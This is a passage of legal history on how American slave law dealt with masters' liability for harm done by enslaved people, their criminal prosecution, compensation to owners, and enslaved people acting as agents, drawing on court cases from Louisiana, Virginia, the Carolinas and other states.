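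*As If the Injury Was Effected by the Natural Elements of Air* (Morris, 1982) quotes the later rules from Louisiana's code of 1838. Article 180 made the master liable for all damage from a slave's "offence or quasi-offence", separately from any punishment of the slave. A quasi-offence was roughly what other American lawyers called a tort. Louisiana was the only slave state outside the common-law tradition, and courts in the other slave states often refused to make masters pay.

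Article 181 let the master abandon the slave to the injured person within three days of the judgment. The injured person then had to sell the slave at a public auction, whereas a Roman victim would have kept him. The proceeds paid the damages and costs, and any surplus went back to the master. If they fell short, the victim bore the difference.

In the earlier example with damages of 100, a Roman owner would not have surrendered a slave worth 150, because he would have lost 50 more than he owed. A Louisiana owner could abandon the slave and receive the remaining 50 after the sale, less costs. Louisiana's rule was also more lenient towards owners who had known about the wrong. A Roman owner who knew lost the right of surrender if he could have prevented the wrong, but under article 181 a Louisiana owner lost it only if he had ordered the wrong.

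*Griffing v. Routh*, decided by the Supreme Court of Louisiana in 1856, shows how far an innocent owner's liability could extend. Routh was away in the North when his overseer sent two enslaved men to capture a runaway hiding in a fodder-house. One of them pushed a broadsword into the fodder to drive him out and fatally wounded him. The dead man belonged to Griffing, and a jury valued him at $1,200. Routh had to pay that sum or abandon the men responsible.

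But masters did not have to pay everything a victim might ask for. In *Boulard v. Calhoun* (1858), which Morris also discusses, enslaved people set Antoinette Boulard adrift on the Red River with her belongings and burned down her house. Their owner's overseers and other white men, who suspected her of trading illegally with slaves, directed the attack. Calhoun, the owner, had tried to talk the leaders out of it. The court held him liable but refused to award punitive damages. Justice Buchanan thought such awards could ruin a blameless master and discourage people from owning slaves.

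### Owners and hirers

Slaveholders often hired out the people they owned to other employers. In *Gaillardet v. Demaries* (1841), decided by the Supreme Court of Louisiana, an enslaved driver carelessly ran a heavy cart into Gaillardet's light carriage. Demaries had hired the driver from someone he never named, and argued that only the owner was liable.

The court decided that the victim could sue either the slave's owner or the hirer, for different reasons. The owner's liability was "one of the burthens of this species of property", whether or not the slave had been acting under his authority. The hirer was liable as an employer, as he would have been for a free driver, so he had to pay for careless driving on the job but would not have had to pay if the driver had rammed the carriage deliberately.

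Owners were therefore liable for more kinds of harm than employers, but could limit their loss by surrendering the slave, while employers normally had to pay in full. The court explained the owner's liability for deliberate wrongs by saying that a free agent would answer for his own misbehaviour. Nobody could sue a slave, so the law made his master liable in his place. This reasoning treats the slave as responsible for what he did.

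The driver of Gaillardet's carriage was also enslaved, and the collision injured him. Gaillardet recovered $200, but nothing for the driver's injuries, because he did not own the driver. In its opinion, the court does not consider compensating the driver himself. The Citing Slavery Project's page on *Gaillardet v. Demaries* lists decisions citing the case as late as 1973, long after slavery ended.

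*Fitzgerald v. Ferguson* (1856), decided by the Supreme Court of Louisiana, made the difference between owners and employers harder to maintain. Ferguson had hired an enslaved man named Ramis from a man named Brunet. While driving a carriage for Ferguson, Ramis ran over Catharine Fitzgerald and her child, leaving Fitzgerald with permanent injuries. The trial court awarded $1,000 against Ferguson and Brunet, and Brunet surrendered Ramis within three days. Ferguson argued that the surrender should release him too.

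If Ferguson had employed a white driver, he would have owed the whole sum. But Chief Justice Merrick thought it unfair to make a temporary employer pay two or three times Ramis's value when the owner had avoided further liability by surrendering him. He quoted the passage from Justinian on liability that follows the slave and described the Roman action as "quasi" in rem, roughly a lawsuit against a thing. On this reasoning, surrendering Ramis released both the owner and Ferguson, and Fitzgerald received only what Ramis sold for at auction. Merrick left open whether surrender would also release an employer who had given skilled work to someone not competent to do it.

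### A fight between two enslaved men

In *Maille v. Blas* (1860), the Supreme Court of Louisiana considered a fight between two enslaved men, Joe and Jack. Joe chased Jack out of a coffee-house and tried to punch him. They fought with pieces of firewood, Jack ran off and found a knife, and both men slashed at each other. Joe died, and his owner, Maille, sued Jack's owner for Joe's value.

The majority made Jack's owner pay. Justice Buchanan said it did not matter who had started the fight, because the loss alone made the owner liable. Justice Voorhies agreed with the result because Jack had committed an offence by killing Joe. His reason depended on Jack being responsible for his actions, yet Joe's part in the fight did not affect what Maille received.

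Merrick dissented because he thought the same standard should apply to both men. Two white men who had wounded each other in such a fight could not have sued each other, since both were in the wrong. He wrote that slaves were not "devoid of reason" but had "a will to control their actions", so an owner's claim often depended on how his own slave had behaved. Louisiana courts had already refused to compensate the owners of one slave who drove carelessly across a railway line and another who fell asleep on the tracks. Merrick also pointed out that if Jack had died instead, his owner would have had as good a claim against Maille.

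The court answered this argument in *Griffing v. Routh*. Routh had argued that the runaway brought his death on himself, and the court replied that hiding in the fodder had not directly caused it. Joe's case was harder for the majority, because his attack led directly to the knife fight. Buchanan did not draw that distinction and said only that the law should discourage slaves from fighting with deadly weapons.

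Merrick's view treated Joe as a responsible person, but it would have benefited only Jack's owner, who would have paid nothing. To support it, Merrick also cited an 1851 decision by France's highest civil court about two animals whose owners had agreed to leave them in a pasture together. One animal injured the other, and the court held that the injured animal's owner could not claim damages because both owners had accepted the same risk.

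## Crimes by enslaved people in the American South

In Louisiana an owner could pay for a slave's wrong or give up the slave, but he had no such choice when the government prosecuted. In 1859 Samuel Hairston, a slaveholder in Patrick County, Virginia, faced losing the labour of a woman named Amy for up to ten years if she went to federal prison. His lawyer, John Howard, argued that the criminal statute did not apply to her because she was not legally a person.

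### United States v. Amy

Amy had stolen a letter with valuables in it from the post office at Union Furnace. An act of 1825 punished "any person" who stole a letter from the mail with two to ten years in prison. The trial judge thought the question of whether a slave was a "person" was too important to decide alone, so he let the trial go ahead, and the jury convicted Amy. Chief Justice Taney then joined the judge in the federal Circuit Court in Virginia to hear Howard's request for a new trial.

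Howard did not dispute the theft. He pointed out that the act punished some postal offences with fines, which a slave could not pay, and others with prison, which takes away a liberty a slave did not have. He also took the Constitution's promise of a jury to mean a jury of one's equals, so Amy's jury would have to consist of twelve slaves, which he expected the judges to find absurd. Finally, he relied on *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which Taney himself had written that the federal government's only power over slaves was to protect their owners' property.

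The government's lawyer, John Gregory, replied that every slave state punished slaves as persons, and asked the judges to look at the prisoner. "There she is," he said. Howard, who was appearing for Hairston, agreed that Amy was a human being, or a "natural person", but denied that she was a legal person with rights and duties. He argued that people treat a horse differently from a bale of goods without giving the horse any rights. Hairston did not object to Virginia punishing Amy in its own way, and Howard told the court that she ought to be "whipped, and sent about her business".

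Taney ruled against him. The Constitution used the word "person" for slaves in its clauses on importing them, returning runaways and counting the population, and he saw no reason to read the word more narrowly in the postal act. He also reasoned that leaving slaves out would defeat the act's purpose, because a thief could train a slave to rob the mail and neither would go to prison. The slave would be outside the act and could not testify against the thief.

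Taney found fines a harder question. Courts usually jailed people until they paid, and a slave owned nothing and could not borrow, so a small fine could keep her in prison for life. Jailing her to make her owner pay would mean "punishing an innocent man for the crime of another." Taney thought Congress could not have had slaves in mind when it set the fines, and he greatly doubted that a court could jail someone for failing to do what the law had made impossible. He did not have to decide this, because Amy's offence carried only imprisonment, which he said slaves feared as much as free people did.

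Virginia's legislators had faced a similar problem two centuries earlier. They punished runaway servants by adding time to their service, but they could not do this to slaves, who already served for life (Finkelman, 2012, *Slavery in the United States*). A 1661 act therefore required English servants who ran away with slaves to serve the extra time the slaves would have owed, as well as their own.

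Howard's other main argument rested on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment. He argued that if the government had to pay for the land under a post office, it could not seize a slave without payment in order to protect the post office. Hairston's loss was the same whether the government took Amy as a person or as property. Howard added that an owner could not lose title to any other kind of property because of what the property itself did.

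Taney answered that the Fifth Amendment covered property that the government took to use as property. If the army pressed a slave into service as a labourer or a wagon driver, it had to pay the owner. But when a court punished a slave, the public was defending itself against a person who had broken the law, and the owner's loss was "incidental", a risk that came with owning people. Taney left it to Congress to decide whether to compensate owners anyway, and refused the new trial.

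### What the states paid for executed slaves

According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day Jan 18, 1771*, nine of the thirteen colonies compensated the owners of executed slaves, starting with Virginia in 1705. Virginia used public funds, whereas under the Code Noir slaveholders funded the compensation.

*The Shape of the Shackles* (Schwarz, 1988) draws on more than four thousand trials of enslaved people in Virginia. Schwarz explains that legislators wanted owners to report serious crimes. The Code Noir's payments probably had the same aim. *The Law Only As an Enemy* (Higginbotham and Jacobs, 1992) describes how the local justices who condemned a slave also set the slave's value and ordered the payment to the owner.

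An act of 1840, summarised in Enduring Connections' *Record #41 from Laws and Legislation Related to Slavery and Free Blacks*, required each justice to estimate the cash price that the slave would fetch at a public sale if the buyers knew of his guilt. The state paid the owner the average of these estimates. If five justices named $450, $500, $500, $550 and $600, the owner received $520.

Some of the valuations survive. The Library of Virginia's *Valuation of Slaves Sentenced to Death* reproduces a list from about 1800 for four men condemned in and around Richmond. The court valued Jack Ditcher at $400, Lewis at £110, King at £80 and Watt at £45 in Virginia money, or about $150. In another case, the legislature awarded an owner $1,325 for a condemned man who hanged himself before the execution. Kentucky's 1852 statute, quoted in the Civil War Governors of Kentucky's *Acquainted with the Value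 of Slaves*, likewise paid the owner if a slave died in jail between conviction and execution.

From 1801 Virginia's governor could sell condemned people to traders who promised to take them out of the United States, and their owners received the same compensation as for an execution. Schwarz counts 628 executions between 1785 and 1865 and at least 983 people sent into exile after 1801. *Burwell Lee*, an unsigned online biography of one of the exiles, reports that the state penitentiary took in 441 condemned prisoners between 1816 and 1842 and sold 413, including at least thirty who had been legally free. The sales recovered some of this compensation, but Schwarz says the system still lost the state considerable money. In 1858 the legislature replaced exile with forced labour on public works.

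### Whether owners reported crimes

Suppose an enslaved man who has committed a capital crime would sell for $800 to a buyer unaware of the crime and $500 to one who knows about it. If the state pays nothing, his owner gets no money for reporting him but can get $800 by quietly selling him in another state. Under Virginia's rule of 1840, the owner receives $500 for reporting him, so hiding the crime is still worth $300, less the risk of being caught, and only a payment of the full $800 would remove the temptation.

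Howard told Taney's court that owners in states that paid no compensation often rushed an accused slave across the state line and sold him. Other states paid half or two-thirds of a slave's value. Howard was arguing for compensation, so he had a reason to exaggerate. He also gave the case for paying less, saying that owners who stood to lose money would keep their slaves under closer control.

North Carolina, first as a colony and then as a state, compensated owners for 86 executions of slaves between 1734 and 1786, by the Equal Justice Initiative's count. By the late 1700s it limited compensation to £80. In its 1792–93 session the legislature rejected a bill to pay owners for executed slaves. The North Carolina General Assembly's *A bill to compensate the owners of slaves who may be executed* (1852) would have had the jury value a slave after finding him guilty and given the owner two-thirds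 of that value.

Payment could also make an owner too willing to hand someone over. Schwarz writes that an owner who could not control a slave might either sell him or let the government execute him and then collect the payment. But Schwarz thinks that trying cases in court probably gave enslaved people some protection from their masters' arbitrary punishments, though not much, because the courts were often unfair too.

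The scheme compensated the owner of the offender, not the victim. In 1738 a slave owned by John Steptoe killed a man owned by John Carter and was executed. Steptoe was entitled to the executed man's value under the act of 1705. Carter had to petition the legislature, according to an entry in *Virginia, slave executions recorded in statewide records*. In Louisiana a century later, an owner in Carter's position could have sued the killer's owner.

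### Trials and witnesses

From 1692 Virginia tried slaves for capital crimes before local justices, without a jury or a right of appeal. Until 1786 the justices did not have to be unanimous to condemn a slave to death. Schwarz cites an 1856 survey that found more than sixty offences for which Virginia could execute a slave but not a white person. Higginbotham and Jacobs report that in 1839 a court condemned a slave for having had writings printed that denied "the right of masters to property in their slaves", a crime that only someone capable of making an argument could commit.

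In 1705 Virginia barred all Black people, enslaved or free, from testifying under oath, so Black defendants could not give sworn evidence for themselves. In 1723 the legislature let Black people testify against slaves in capital trials if other evidence supported their testimony. In 1732 it barred even Black Christians from testifying in any other trial, because of their "base and corrupt natures". Courts could therefore sentence a slave to death partly on the testimony of people whom the legislature considered too dishonest to testify about a white man's debts.

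These witnesses also faced a harsher penalty for lying than white witnesses, who faced fines or prison. Before a Black witness who was not a Christian testified, the court warned him that if he lied, his ears would be nailed to the pillory and cut off, and he would receive thirty-nine lashes. The threat makes sense only if the witness understood the duty to tell the truth, which the legislature had doubted.

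Later acts let Black witnesses testify in more cases among Black people, but Virginia did not admit their testimony on equal terms until 1867. Excluding it protected white defendants, as Taney had recognised in his example of the thief and the mail. In 1806 somebody poisoned George Wythe, a signer of the Declaration of Independence, and members of his household. Suspicion fell on his grandnephew, who had forged cheques in Wythe's name and stood to inherit. According to Higginbotham and Jacobs, the court acquitted him mainly because the best evidence came from Black witnesses. Wythe's servants were free, so the rule depended on race and not only on slavery.

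### State v. Mann and the master's power

Courts would not hear testimony from enslaved witnesses, so a master who beat someone in front of only those witnesses had little to fear. In *State v. Mann* (1829), the Supreme Court of North Carolina went further and decided that the defendant had committed no crime. John Mann had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia from her owner for a year. While he was punishing her for a small offence, she ran off. He called to her to stop, and when she did not, he shot and wounded her. A jury had convicted him of assault.

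Judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the conviction. He held that a hirer had the same authority over a slave as her owner during the hire, and that the criminal courts could not punish either for a battery on her. The state's lawyers had compared masters with parents and teachers, whom the law allowed to use only moderate force. Ruffin replied that parents and teachers discipline children for the children's own good, whereas a slave worked for someone else's profit and had no reason to obey except force. The master's power therefore "must be absolute, to render the submission of the slave perfect". Ruffin admitted this was harsh, and said that as a man he found it repugnant. Lydia's owner could still sue Mann if the wound had lowered her value.

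Ruffin was protecting whoever controlled the enslaved person. He was not saying that an enslaved person could never be the victim of an assault, since North Carolina did punish strangers who beat slaves. If Lydia had shot Mann, the state could have tried her as a person responsible for her acts.

The master's power did have an outer limit. In 1669 Virginia had excused masters whose slaves died under punishment, on the theory that nobody would deliberately "destroy his own estate". Later courts did not accept that assumption. Finkelman mentions a North Carolina master executed in 1839 for torturing a slave to death over several months, and a Virginian imprisoned for a similar killing in 1851. The law gave enslaved people less protection from violence short of death. In *State v. Celia* (1855), Missouri's courts held that an enslaved woman had no right to kill her master in resisting his sexual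 assaults. Higginbotham and Jacobs found no reported case in which Virginia prosecuted a white man for sexually assaulting a Black woman before the Civil War.

Historians disagree about whether it was contradictory for the law to treat enslaved people as both property and persons. Higginbotham and Kopytoff, in *Property First, Humanity Second*, find that judges in Virginia's civil cases fairly consistently recognised an enslaved person's humanity as long as it did not interfere with the owner's property. Criminal trials fit that pattern less easily, since an execution destroyed the property. By compensating the owner, a state could hang the person and still protect most of the owner's investment.

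### Madison's "mixed character"

American politicians had argued since independence about whether slaves were property or people, and changed sides when it suited them. In 1776, when Congress debated dividing taxes among the states by population, Southern delegates insisted that slaves were property and should not count. Thomas Lynch of South Carolina asked why his state should pay more for slaves than for sheep. Benjamin Franklin replied that sheep, unlike slaves, would never revolt. By 1787 the question was how many seats each state would have in Congress, and, as Finkelman recounts, the Southerners now wanted slaves to count as people. William Paterson of New Jersey asked whether Virginians got extra votes in their own state's elections for the slaves they owned. The delegates compromised by counting three-fifths of the enslaved population.

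James Madison defended the three-fifths compromise in *Federalist* 54 (1788), one of the essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to win support for the Constitution. He attributed the argument to an imagined Southerner, who says that the Constitution rightly treats slaves "in the mixed character of persons and of property". They resemble property, the Southerner argues, because a master can sell them, make them work for him and beat them at will. But the law also protects their lives and limbs, even against the master, and punishes them for violence against others. He concludes that the law therefore regards a slave as "a moral person", not a mere article of property.

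The claim about punishment was accurate, but the one about protection was doubtful even in Madison's own state. According to Schwarz, Virginia could not charge a master with manslaughter for killing a slave while "correcting" him until it changed its law in 1788. After *Mann*, a master in North Carolina could shoot and wound a slave without committing a crime. Madison's Southerner also concedes that slaves would deserve an equal share of representation if the law restored the rights it had taken from them. Until then, the three-fifths count gave extra seats in Congress to the states that enslaved them.

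## Harm done by enslaved people and the masters who did not pay

Criminal courts could have an enslaved person whipped or hanged, but neither punishment compensated the owner of a burned barn. Louisiana made the master pay for the damage or give up the slave, while judges in the other slave states often left the barn's owner to bear the loss.

They often relied on *Snee v. Trice*, an 1802 decision of the Court of Appeals of South Carolina. Enslaved workers had taken fire into a field they were clearing for a planter named Trice, probably to cook on. The morning was still and the fire burned low. Towards midday the wind rose and blew the embers onto Snee's corn-house, which burned down with 300 bushels of corn inside. Trice was away from home. Snee sued him for the value of the corn.

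### Cattle, dogs and hired servants

The English common law had no rules for slavery, so Southern judges looked for something similar that it did cover. Morris finds three candidates, each of which would have given Snee a different claim: cattle, vicious domestic animals and hired servants.

The rule for cattle was the hardest on owners. A farmer had a duty to fence in his herd, so if it got out and trampled a neighbour's crops, he had to pay however careful he had been. Under this strict liability, Trice would have owed Snee for all the corn. The rule for dogs was milder, because judges presumed domestic animals were harmless. An owner paid only if he knew his particular animal was dangerous, so Snee would have had to prove that Trice knew these workers were reckless with fire. Under the rule for hired servants, a master paid for carelessness in the work he gave them, but not for harm they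 did on purpose without his authority, so Snee would have won if the workers had tended the fire badly but not if they had burned his corn-house out of spite.

Judges rarely discussed whether slaves were comparable to cattle. In *Campbell v. Staiert* (1818), an enslaved man had cut timber on a neighbour's land, and Chief Justice Taylor of the Supreme Court of North Carolina rejected the comparison. He wrote that cattle wander and do damage unless someone fences them in, but that an owner has no duty to confine his slaves. Even if the owner had such a duty, it would be "a monstrous thing to charge him with their depredations." Morris cannot tell from so short an opinion whether Taylor cared more about treating slaves as persons or about sparing their masters from liability.

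In *Wright v. Weatherly* (Tennessee, 1835), an enslaved man named Andrew killed another, Jerry, in a knife fight, and Jerry's owner sued Andrew's owner for Jerry's value. Jerry's owner won at trial but lost on appeal. Judge Green said the rule for vicious animals would not have helped Jerry's owner, because Andrew's owner had not known Andrew to be violent. Green also thought the comparison with animals was a poor one, because a slave was "an intelligent, moral agent" who would have had to answer to the people he wronged, like anyone else, if his rights and liabilities had not disappeared into his master's ownership.

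In *Ewing v. Thompson*, decided by the Missouri Supreme Court in 1850, the whole claim depended on the rule for animals. According to the court's summary of the trial, Ewing had sent an enslaved man named Anderson to work on a public road, as the law required. The overseer let Anderson go late on Saturday morning. At twilight Anderson fought with another enslaved man, Henry, at a steamboat landing, and Henry died. The trial judge told the jury that Henry's owner had to prove that Anderson had a murderous disposition, that Ewing knew about it, that Ewing carelessly let him go about freely, and that Anderson killed Henry while at large. The jury found for Henry's owner.

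Judge Napton reversed the decision. He called a slave "a responsible moral agent", answerable for his own wrongs, and reasoned that a murderous disposition in a rational being would be a sign of insanity if it meant a beast's thirst for blood. A master could not guard against such a disposition in a slave as he could in an animal, because the law did not let him kill a slave or shut him up like a dangerous beast.

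Morris adds that both animal rules threatened the criminal law. Animals have no moral agency, so a court that treated a slave like an ox in a lawsuit for damages might have given slaves a defence against punishment. John Howard unsuccessfully tried a similar defence for Amy in 1859.

The hired servant was also a poor match for the slave. An English servant had agreed to do a limited job for pay. A victim could sue him, and so could a master who had to pay for his mistake. None of this was true of a slave, but no other rule was a closer match.

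### The fear of ruin

Elihu Bay, the judge at Snee's trial, told the jury that English servants were careful because they would have to answer to their masters for any damage, whereas slaves had nothing to pay with. If masters had to pay for all their slaves' negligence, he said, they would be "at the mercy of their numerous slaves", who could ruin them by damaging other people's property. Bay accepted that owners were liable for slaves who served the public in a trade, such as ferrymen and blacksmiths, but not for what a slave did privately without the owner's knowledge or approval. The jury still gave Snee the full value of his corn.

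The full court set the verdict aside. According to Bay's report, the judges said that slaves had "a volition of their own" and could do great harm when their masters were too far away to stop them. They therefore excused Trice partly because his workers could make their own choices, which also made it possible to punish them for crimes. The judges added that the fire looked more like an accident than negligence, and that it would be unjust to hold a man liable for a fire he knew nothing about.

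Morris suggests that Bay may have been thinking of the recent slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, but admits that nobody can tell whether judges like him expected liability to ruin masters. Noxal surrender, as in Rome, would have addressed much of that concern.

The Court of Appeals of South Carolina said that "other salutary checks" worked better than damages, but did not say what they were. Morris thinks Bay had in mind either a criminal prosecution or a private request to the master. In *White v. Chambers* (1796), a case about an insolent slave, a court that included Bay had advised offended white men to complain to the master first, and trusted that a courteous master would put things right. By that standard, Snee should have asked Trice for the money and trusted him to pay voluntarily.

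### Two reports of the same case

Another report of *Snee v. Trice*, by Judge Brevard, contradicts Bay's. In Brevard's version, the judges all agreed that the English rule for servants did apply to slaves, so a master had to pay for harm caused by a slave's carelessness in lawful work that the master had ordered or allowed. They granted a new trial because the evidence was weak and the question was new.

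Brevard's report was still unpublished in 1838, and in the meantime judges relied on Bay's. In *Wingis v. Smith* (1825), Judge Nott of the Court of Appeals of South Carolina took Bay's report to mean that masters were liable for their slaves' negligence only in the public trades. He wrote that a master's own interest gave better security against misconduct than any liability could. This seems doubtful, because an owner has good reason to stop his slaves from damaging his own property but less reason to protect a neighbour's if he never has to pay for the damage.

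The jurist Pufendorf had argued that a master should be liable for harm done by his slave, up to the slave's value, because the victim would have had a claim against a free man and the master had taken that claim away by enslaving him. Nott knew of this opposing argument, but he noted that another jurist, Grotius, disagreed, and decided that it would be dangerous to experiment.

South Carolina's judges soon retreated. In 1832 they made owners pay for damage caused by enslaved men who commanded schooners and steered them carelessly. Six years later, in *O'Connell v. Strong*, Judge Butler of the state's Court of Appeals compared the two reports of *Snee* and preferred Brevard's. He wrote that a master was liable for a slave's negligence in authorised work, just as he was for any other servant's. But the worker in that case, Padget, was a hired white man who had used fire to clear a field, and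 the jury had decided in his employer's favour. Butler's statement about slaves therefore went beyond what he had to decide. In *Brown v. Griffin* in 1860, the same court still called *Snee* "the leading case" and said it did not need to consider whether masters were liable for their slaves' negligence.

### "Air, or fire"

Even the rule for servants left many victims without a claim, because it covered only harm done while working for the master. In *Cawthorn v. Deas* (1835), a Supreme Court of Alabama case, a man alleged that Cawthorn's slaves had carelessly destroyed his corn. The trial judge told the jury that slaves were always presumed to be under their master's control, and that the master was therefore liable for their negligence.

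The Supreme Court reversed this decision. It conceded that slavery in Alabama resembled Roman slavery far more than anything in English law. It also conceded that under the English rule, nobody would compensate the victim of a slave who had acted without his master's authority. Punishment might prevent such harm, but the victim would no more be paid than if the harm had come from "the natural elements of air, or fire." The court still felt bound to apply the English rule.

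In *Parham v. Blackwelder* (1848), an enslaved man had taken his master's wagon onto a neighbour's land, cut a load of wood and brought it back to his master's yard. Thomas Ruffin held that the master was not liable, because a person answers for another's wrong only if he ordered it, or approved it afterwards and took the benefit. Ruffin had made the master's power absolute in *State v. Mann*, and Morris observes that absolute power should logically have brought absolute liability. The neighbour's lawyers objected that nobody could sue the slave. Ruffin replied that suing a poor servant was seldom worth much either, and that the law made up for this by whipping slaves for minor wrongs that were not crimes when free people did them.

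Ruffin was probably right that most victims would have recovered little from a poor servant. But a poor servant kept his wages and might be able to pay later, whereas a slave's earnings went to the master. Green had also thought, in *Wright*, that because the law gave masters everything their slaves produced, it was fair for masters to pay for at least some of the harm.

Napton had excused the master in *Ewing* because he held that a master's power over a slave was limited, and so his responsibility was too. *Mann* would suggest the opposite reason for excusing him. Courts could therefore start from either view of the master's power and still leave the victim uncompensated.

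In *Leggett v. Simmons* (1846), the Mississippi Supreme Court ruled for a master who had plainly been careless, so the ruling can't be explained by the reason judges often gave, that it was unfair to charge a master who had done nothing wrong. The master had given spirits to one of his own slaves and to a visiting slave who belonged to someone else. Noise woke him, and he went out with a gun, which went off when the visitor rushed at him. He let the visitor stay. Later he woke again and saw the visitor chasing the other man and threatening to kill him. He went back inside when the quarrel seemed to die down, and in the morning the visitor was dead. The court called the master "censurable and blamable", but overturned a verdict for the dead man's value because the master had not authorised the killing.

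### The Arkansas proposal

The Arkansas Supreme Court gave the fullest account of the problem in *McConnell v. Hardeman* (1854). An enslaved man had ridden off on McConnell's horse, and McConnell sued the man's owner. Chief Justice Watkins noted that a servant, unlike a slave, kept what he earned and could, at least in theory, be sued for his own wrongs. His first impression was that the master ought to pay. He thought the unnamed "checks" in *Snee* must have meant corporal punishment, which gave the victim no money. He considered *Parham* the best-reasoned decision on the other side, but suggested that Ruffin had misunderstood the nature of slavery.

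Watkins nevertheless thought it unsafe to depart from what the other common-law states had decided. Arkansas statutes made masters pay for their slaves' trespasses without any upper limit, and he worried that this could ruin a master. He therefore applied the statutes only to acts that were crimes or that the statutes named. As Morris explains, killing or poisoning a neighbour's horse was a crime, but taking one, as McConnell had described it, was not covered, so McConnell lost.

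Watkins then asked the legislature to consider making masters liable for all their slaves' trespasses, up to the value of the slave. Missouri already had such a cap for certain wrongs. If a slave worth $900 did $2,000 of damage to a neighbour's property, the neighbour would bear the whole loss under the general rule in the common-law states. If an Arkansas statute covered the act, the master would pay all $2,000. Under Watkins's proposal, the master would pay $900 and the neighbour would bear the remaining $1,100.

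When a statute did cover an act, the Arkansas Supreme Court enforced it even against an owner who was not at fault. In *Graham vs. Roark*, enslaved workers had destroyed a neighbour's crops and taken his fence rails on an overseer's orders. Their owner was out of the state and later said he regretted it. The court still made him pay, and the judges thought it right that he should bear the loss rather than the neighbour.

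Watkins hoped that wider liability would remove "many causes of jealousy and ill-feeling" against slaveholders. In Tennessee, Green wrote that the majority who owned no slaves badly needed protection. Morris argues that resentment among non-slaveholders pushed some judges and legislators towards making masters pay, especially in Arkansas, Missouri and Tennessee, where slaveholders were less dominant. He admits that the evidence is thin. Tennessee's legislature did not act on Green's request, and Missouri's court interpreted the state's statute narrowly. Morris also gives weight to English legal tradition and the views of individual judges.

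### When hired slaves were hurt at work

Slaveholders were in a stronger position when someone else's carelessness injured an enslaved person they had hired out. In the North, the fellow-servant rule barred workers from suing their employer for injuries caused by a fellow worker. Finkelman's *Northern Labor Law and Southern Slave Law* examines why most Southern courts refused to apply this rule to slaves.

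The most influential statement of the fellow-servant rule was *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842), by Chief Justice Shaw of Massachusetts. A switchman's mistake had derailed a train and crushed the hand of its engineer, Nicholas Farwell. Shaw reasoned that Farwell's wage of two dollars a day included payment for the risk, and that workers could watch one another, report carelessness and leave if the employer did nothing. Finkelman finds this unrealistic, since Farwell could not have inspected every switch along the line. Farwell could still sue the switchman, but a worker injured by a careless slave would have had nobody to sue if the rule had applied.

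Shaw's reasoning made even less sense for an enslaved worker. In *Louisville and Nashville Railroad v. Yandell* (1856), a Kentucky case, an engineer drove too fast while adding cars to a train and crushed the leg of an enslaved man named Henry, who later lost it. The court let Henry's owner recover Henry's lost value from the railway. It reasoned that a slave could not safely reprimand a white colleague and had to stay at his post even if he might lose his life.

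The Supreme Court of Georgia had reached a similar conclusion in *Scudder v. Woodbridge* (1846). Ned, an enslaved carpenter hired for a steamboat trip from Savannah to St. Mary's, was helping to get the boat off when he was caught in the water-wheel and drowned. Judge Lumpkin said that both the owner's interest and humanity to the slave ruled out the fellow-servant defence, and warned that no hired slave's life would be safe if owners could not sue. Finkelman thinks the owner's interest mattered more. If the defence had applied, slaveholders would have borne the cost of these accidents, and courts generally protected slaveholders when they had to choose between them and industrialists.

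Some judges also relied on racist claims about ability, even when the evidence contradicted them. In *Randolph v. Hill* (1836), a Virginia mine owner, Randolph, had sent an enslaved foreman down with a lamp to test for foul air. The foreman reported that the mine was safe, but the workers who followed him fell ill, and one of them, hired from Hill, fell into shallow water and apparently drowned. Judge Carr admitted that the foreman was experienced and trusted, yet asked whether it was enough to rely on one person, "and that a negro slave". The judges divided equally, so the verdict for Hill stood.

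In *Gorman v. Campbell* (1853), Lumpkin required hirers to protect slaves from their own decisions. A man named London went into the water against orders to help free a steamboat. The captain watched him work for about half an hour before the current swept him away. Lumpkin made the hirer pay and wrote that slaves were "incapable of self-preservation", so hirers might have to chain them to keep them out of danger. A criminal court would have held London responsible for his choices. Louisiana's judges were also inconsistent. In 1860, the same year Merrick stressed that slaves had a will, the court in a steamboat case there called a slave "a passive being".

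Owners also tried to protect their investment by contract. Some hired men out to mines on condition that they stayed above ground, or to railway builders who had to keep them away from explosives. Ruffin used this practice to justify a different rule for North Carolina. In *Ponton v. Wilmington & Weldon Railroad* (1858), a switchman's negligence had killed a hired slave. Ruffin held that the owner could not recover without proof of gross negligence by the railway, because the owner could have demanded protection in the contract and had not.

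North Carolina's court had also ruled against an owner in *Heathcock v. Pennington* (1850). The owner had hired out an enslaved boy of ten or eleven to a gold mine, where he had to drive a horse through a January night without an overcoat. Shortly before dawn the boy, drowsy and in the dark, walked towards the horse, fell into the pit and died. The court decided that the boy's own negligence had contributed to the accident, so the hirer owed the owner nothing.

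## Enslaved people who made contracts for their owners

Ruffin expected owners to protect the people they hired out by bargaining for better terms. Slaveholders also left much bargaining to enslaved people, who took on freight, bought leather and ran shops for their owners. When one of these deals went wrong, a court had to decide whether an enslaved person, who could not make a contract of his own, had bound his owner to the deal.

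Elizabeth Tippett's *Enslaved Agents* (2021) collects about 85 such cases, mostly from 1798 to 1863. In one of the earliest, *Booth v. L'Esperanza* (1798), pirates had plundered a ship and three people were left aboard: an elderly enslaved man who had been in command, a free Black man, and a young Spaniard who claimed the ship for the pirates. A South Carolina court decided that the ship belonged to the enslaved captain's owner, who had authorised him to command it. The judge remarked that slaves sailed most of the local coasting vessels and often commanded them, so the general policy on slaves had to "admit of exceptions in particular cases."

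Other cases involve farms, a tannery and blacksmiths' shops. Tippett also draws on the historian Juliet Walker's account of Simon Gray, a riverboat captain owned by a Mississippi lumber company. Gray negotiated prices, gave credit, collected the company's bills and supervised white workers. The company paid him $20 a month, which saved it about $2,000 a year in a white captain's wages.

Eighty-five cases is a small sample, and it includes only deals that ended in court. The facts come from white litigants, who often gained by exaggerating or playing down what the enslaved person had done. Because enslaved people could rarely testify, their own accounts are almost entirely missing.

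### Jack's contract and Andrew Shaw's

Jack was the enslaved captain of a boat on the Savannah River. Richard Chastain called to him from a landing and asked him to carry some cotton down to Augusta, and Jack agreed. The cotton burned before it reached Augusta, and Chastain sued the boat's owners.

In *Chastain v. Bowman* (1833), the Court of Appeals of South Carolina held the owners of Jack, an enslaved man, to a contract he had made for them. Judge Johnson wrote that a master could make his slave his agent, and saw no difference between appointing a slave and a free man. He held that no condition, "however degraded", disqualified anyone from acting as a private agent. He added that a master was liable "even for the act of his dog" if the dog had acted on his command.

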